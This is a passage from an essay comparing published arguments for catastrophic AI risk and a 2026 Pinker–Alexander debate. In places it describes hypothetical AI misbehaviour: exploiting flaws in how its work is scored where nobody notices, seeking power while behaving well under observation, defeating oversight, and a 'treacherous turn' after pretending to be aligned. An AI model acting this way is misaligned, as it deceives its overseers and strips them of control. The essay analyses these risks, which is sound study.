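Dung's third premise is easier to satisfy than it looks, because it requires only some powerful systems to be misaligned, not most or even many. If dozens of governments and companies can build such systems, every one of them has to get alignment right the first time for each dangerous system it builds.

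The fourth premise is more open to objection. Dung concedes that human motives are messy, and that an AI with similarly messy motives might have some trait that deters it from seizing power. He replies that current training methods seem to produce tidier motives, with a reward function that determines the system's final goal. Turner, who wrote his thesis on power-seeking, came to regard that view of reward as a serious misconception. Dung also replies that the usefulness of power might still outweigh an AI's other tendencies. That may be true, but it leaves the premise as a guess about minds that nobody has built yet.

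### Two premises and four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025), published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, is a third version and the shortest. Its argument has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity.

The authors then ask how each premise could be false. The first is false if there is a technical plateau, because the science proves too hard, or a cultural plateau, because humanity bans the research. The second is false if powerful systems have goals that leave people alive (alignment), or if people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). The authors estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each of these four survival stories fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

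The risk estimate depends heavily on how much confidence someone has in each story. Someone who gives each story a 90 percent chance gets a risk of one in ten thousand, while someone who gives each 10 percent gets about 66 percent. Cappelen and colleagues also describe an "alignment fan", who gives the four stories 10, 20, 50 and 40 percent and so gets a risk of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent. They think it takes unreasonable confidence to bring the figure close to zero. For example, someone who gives even odds that neither plateau happens must be 90 percent sure that alignment or oversight will work to keep the risk down to 5 percent.

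This is the same kind of multiplication that Soares criticised. Four even chances multiply to one in sixteen, as his rule predicts for any four-step argument. He would say this makes the danger look too small, whereas Cappelen and colleagues use it to show that the danger is too large to ignore. They also say their approach shifts the burden of proof to sceptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive. Sceptics needn't accept that burden if they think nobody has shown that extremely powerful AI would be dangerous.

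The most original part of the article is its case against oversight. Shutdown switches, human supervisors and lie detectors for AI all fail occasionally, and the article considers the risk over a few thousand years. An annual risk of 0.1 percent would compound to about 86 percent over two thousand years. Better AI could help people make AI safer, but new abilities will sometimes arrive before the safeguards for them. And as long as systems seem safe, developers will keep making them more powerful.

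Carlsmith writes about a loss of power by 2070 and Dung about one by 2100. Cappelen and colleagues write about humanity failing to survive, which for them includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. If AI held political power but left people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, humanity would be disempowered by Dung's definition but would have survived by theirs. Refuting one of these arguments therefore doesn't refute the others, even though all three are by philosophers and state their premises.

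### A conference paper, a bestseller and an official report

Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* for machine-learning researchers, and set out to ground the case for AI risk in how developers train large models. The paper first appeared in 2022, and the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's largest conferences, accepted it for 2024.

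The paper describes three developments that could follow one another. First, a system may learn to exploit mistakes in how people score its work. If it also understands that it is an AI in training, it can do this selectively, where nobody will notice. Next, it may develop goals that go beyond its training tasks and differ from what its developers want. Finally, it may seek power to achieve those goals, and behave well while people are watching. The paper supports each step with experiments where possible and identifies which parts are speculative. Its account of where the goals might come from fills the gap left by Dung's fourth premise. It argues that the problem is serious enough to deserve research, but does not try to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

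In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. In the first part, they argue that developers grow modern AI instead of designing it, that it will therefore end up with strange preferences nobody chose, and that humanity would lose a conflict with it. The second part is a fictional story of how this might happen. In the third, they call for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence.

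Some of the most useful criticism of the book came from people who share many of its concerns. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that it moves too easily from AI with imperfect goals to AI with catastrophic ones. He also thought it separates AI before and after superintelligence too sharply, as though lessons from the first could not help with the second. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, made the related complaint that its argument still needs a sudden leap in ability but hardly defends one. Hanson attacked this premise in 2008. The best-known popular version of the case still relies on it, although Carlsmith and others had already written versions that could do without it.

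The *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, reviews what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how people are trying to manage the risks. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, chairs it, and more than a hundred experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Loss of control is one of many risks it covers, along with cyberattacks, biological weapons and effects on jobs, and experts on the panel disagree about how likely it is. A government can cite the report as a fair account of the evidence, but it doesn't lay out a chain of premises for the case for AI risk that a critic could try to refute.

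### How they do on the four tests

| Text | Year | Venue | Explicit premises | Reception by other proponents | Replies that engage with its claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2021 | Report; short version for an academic collection | Six | Soares praised the reasoning and rejected the odds | Soares; Garfinkel and other reviewers |
| Dung | 2024 | *AI & Society* | Five | Cappelen and colleagues called it excellent | Cappelen and colleagues use denials of its premises as survival stories |
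| Cappelen and colleagues | 2025 | *Philosophy of AI* | Two | A framework that fits many different estimates | Svarc |
| Ngo, Chan and Mindermann | 2022 | Machine-learning conference, 2024 | Three linked claims, with no formal conclusion | Dung took his definition of alignment from it | Conference referees |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Trade book | A clear conclusion, but no numbered premises | Divided, mainly over its near-certainty | MacAskill; Collier |
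| *International AI Safety Report* | 2026 | Official report | No | Written by a panel with opposing views | It surveys arguments and does not make one |

Critics can cite all six texts, and most have fixed wording. Carlsmith changed his estimate, but this is a minor flaw because his premises have stayed the same. The official report is less stable because each edition replaces the last. Three of the six texts state premises from which a conclusion follows. None is generally accepted by proponents.

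Carlsmith's report comes closest to a canonical argument. It does not depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities, an assumption that had divided proponents, and its acknowledgements thank Christiano, Cotra, Grace, Ngo, Shah, Soares and Yudkowsky. Their input does not mean they endorsed the argument, however, and Soares's comments show that he and Carlsmith disagree widely even though both think the argument is a good one. If a critic refuted Carlsmith's premise that there are strong incentives to build APS systems, Soares could reply that his own worry never depended on the definition of APS systems.

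Other writers have adapted the report's argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has a table that matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, and notes that the two sets are closely related but not identical. Dung's argument has a similar structure to Carlsmith's but different premises, partly because the philosopher David Thorstad had criticised Carlsmith for leaving some steps implicit. Cappelen and colleagues observe that denying any one of Dung's premises gives a survival story, but they chose two premises of their own.

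Each change may be an improvement, but together they recreate a problem that critics had on the forums. The case now exists in several careful versions, and a reader has to work out which one a given proponent holds. Academic incentives may encourage this, since a philosopher can publish a new formulation of an argument but will find it hard to publish an article that only endorses someone else's.

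Academics who discuss the case tend to cite several texts together. Thorstad attributes the argument that AI will seek power and cause a catastrophe to Bostrom, Carlsmith and Ngo, among others. Swoboda and colleagues cite Bostrom, Dung and the philosopher Toby Ord for the claim that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to superintelligence. This is normal scholarly practice, and it shows that the academic versions are being read. It also suggests that no single version has become the standard one for critics to address.

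Outside universities, most people still argue without stating all their premises. Koçak and colleagues analysed podcast interviews and found that 76 percent of the speakers' conclusions about AI depended on at least one unstated premise. The typical chain of reasoning had about five premises, as many as Dung's.

### Pinker and Alexander, autumn 2026

A public dispute in 2026 gives a better idea of what people now treat as the case. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, is a long-standing sceptic. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is one of the best-known writers to come out of the LessWrong community. Some of Pinker's social media posts annoyed Alexander, who challenged him to a debate. Pinker (2026) replied on 26 September with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* in the online magazine Quillette. According to its subtitle, the dangers of AI are real but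 "doomerism" may be counterproductive. Pinker offered four arguments and invited Alexander to answer them in writing.

*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), dated 6 October, opens by quoting Pinker's first argument. In it, Pinker criticises "doomer scenarios" in general and refers readers to his earlier exchange with Scott Aaronson. He objects that such scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

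Alexander answers with his own argument, that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, so at some point AI will be more intelligent than people. He says he needs "nothing more complicated" than this. To show that it is reasonable to compare intelligence, he cites research finding that rats, primates and birds that are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. He finds the same pattern across generations of AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts. He also links to earlier posts on his blogs.

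On the first and most basic of the four arguments, Pinker responds to a general picture, and Alexander defends reasoning he has just written. Neither turns to Carlsmith, Dung or the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, although Alexander had reviewed the book a year earlier.

Carlsmith names Pinker among the critics whose objections he hoped to take into account, and a footnote in his report deals with Pinker's objection that intelligence is a collection of separate mechanisms. Carlsmith accepts that intelligence has many dimensions and invites anyone who dislikes the word to replace it with a list of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. His first premise only requires systems that are better than people at some tasks that bring power, so it could be true even if Pinker is right.

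Pinker's point about observation and experiment is harder to dismiss, but how much it matters depends on the version of the case. It hardly affects Carlsmith's argument, in which systems could learn about the world for years after people deploy them. It is a more serious objection to Soares, who thinks an AI would mostly need good enough thinking to develop world-ending technology, such as tiny machines that enter everyone's bloodstream. If designing such machines would take years of failed experiments, people would have more time to notice.

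Pinker (2026) continued the exchange on 23 November with a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, judged Alexander and Pinker in Rand's voice and put the essay's length at fifty pages. The satire also gives a useful account of how little they disagree on policy. Both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and neither wants a ban. Alexander puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 25 to 30 percent, and Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points".

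Carlsmith's central estimate varied with his mood, but he published it with six parts that a sceptic can question one at a time. Pinker can only question Alexander's single figure of 25 to 30 percent as a whole. The figure also shows that Alexander does not accept the conclusion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, unless he thinks that nobody is likely to build superintelligence with present methods. His argument about GPT-9 suggests that he does not think this.

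### What the AI systems of 2026 have changed

The premises about ability have become much easier to defend. In 2021 Carlsmith gave a 65 percent chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070. Dung's first premise depended on the possibility that developers could reach AGI by making language models larger, perhaps with moderate adjustments. Alexander reminds Pinker that in 2022 the sceptic Gary Marcus was pointing out that language models could not add one trophy to two. By October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The first of the four survival stories, a technical plateau below human ability, now looks the hardest to believe.

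The Navier–Stokes result is weaker evidence about Carlsmith's second premise. His main doubt was whether combining planning with strategic awareness would be very useful, since collections of specialised tools could do most tasks. Mathematics is a poor test of this because a system can find a proof without taking into account what it would gain from power over people.

Progress in ability has a limited direct effect on Carlsmith's estimate. If a reader treats his first two premises as certain and keeps his other original figures, the product is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or just under 10 percent. Anyone defending a higher figure has to argue that alignment is harder than he thought, or that people will be worse at correcting mistakes. Fast progress can indirectly support that argument by leaving researchers less time. Carlsmith's figure for the third premise took into account that they might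 have fifty years to work on the problem, and Soares said he would be much more optimistic if AGI arrived after 2070.

The steady improvement that Alexander describes has made it harder to defend the claim that a dangerous system will appear with little warning from weaker ones. People have been able to use and study each generation of GPT before the next arrived. Proponents whose argument relies on a sudden jump must now explain why it is still to come. Soares answers that a deadly machine whose design is 90 percent right does not do 90 percent of the damage, so steady progress in thinking could still produce an abrupt change in what AI can do. Carlsmith found this unconvincing as a general rule, because the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and improved from there.

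Evidence about the premises on alignment is much harder to interpret. Millions of people use AI systems that mostly do as they ask, and an optimist can fairly count this as a sign that training works. But as Carlsmith pointed out in 2021, a misaligned system could keep pretending to be aligned long after deployment, before making what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Good behaviour therefore becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems become more capable of planning such a pretence, unless researchers find a way to check what a system is aiming at.
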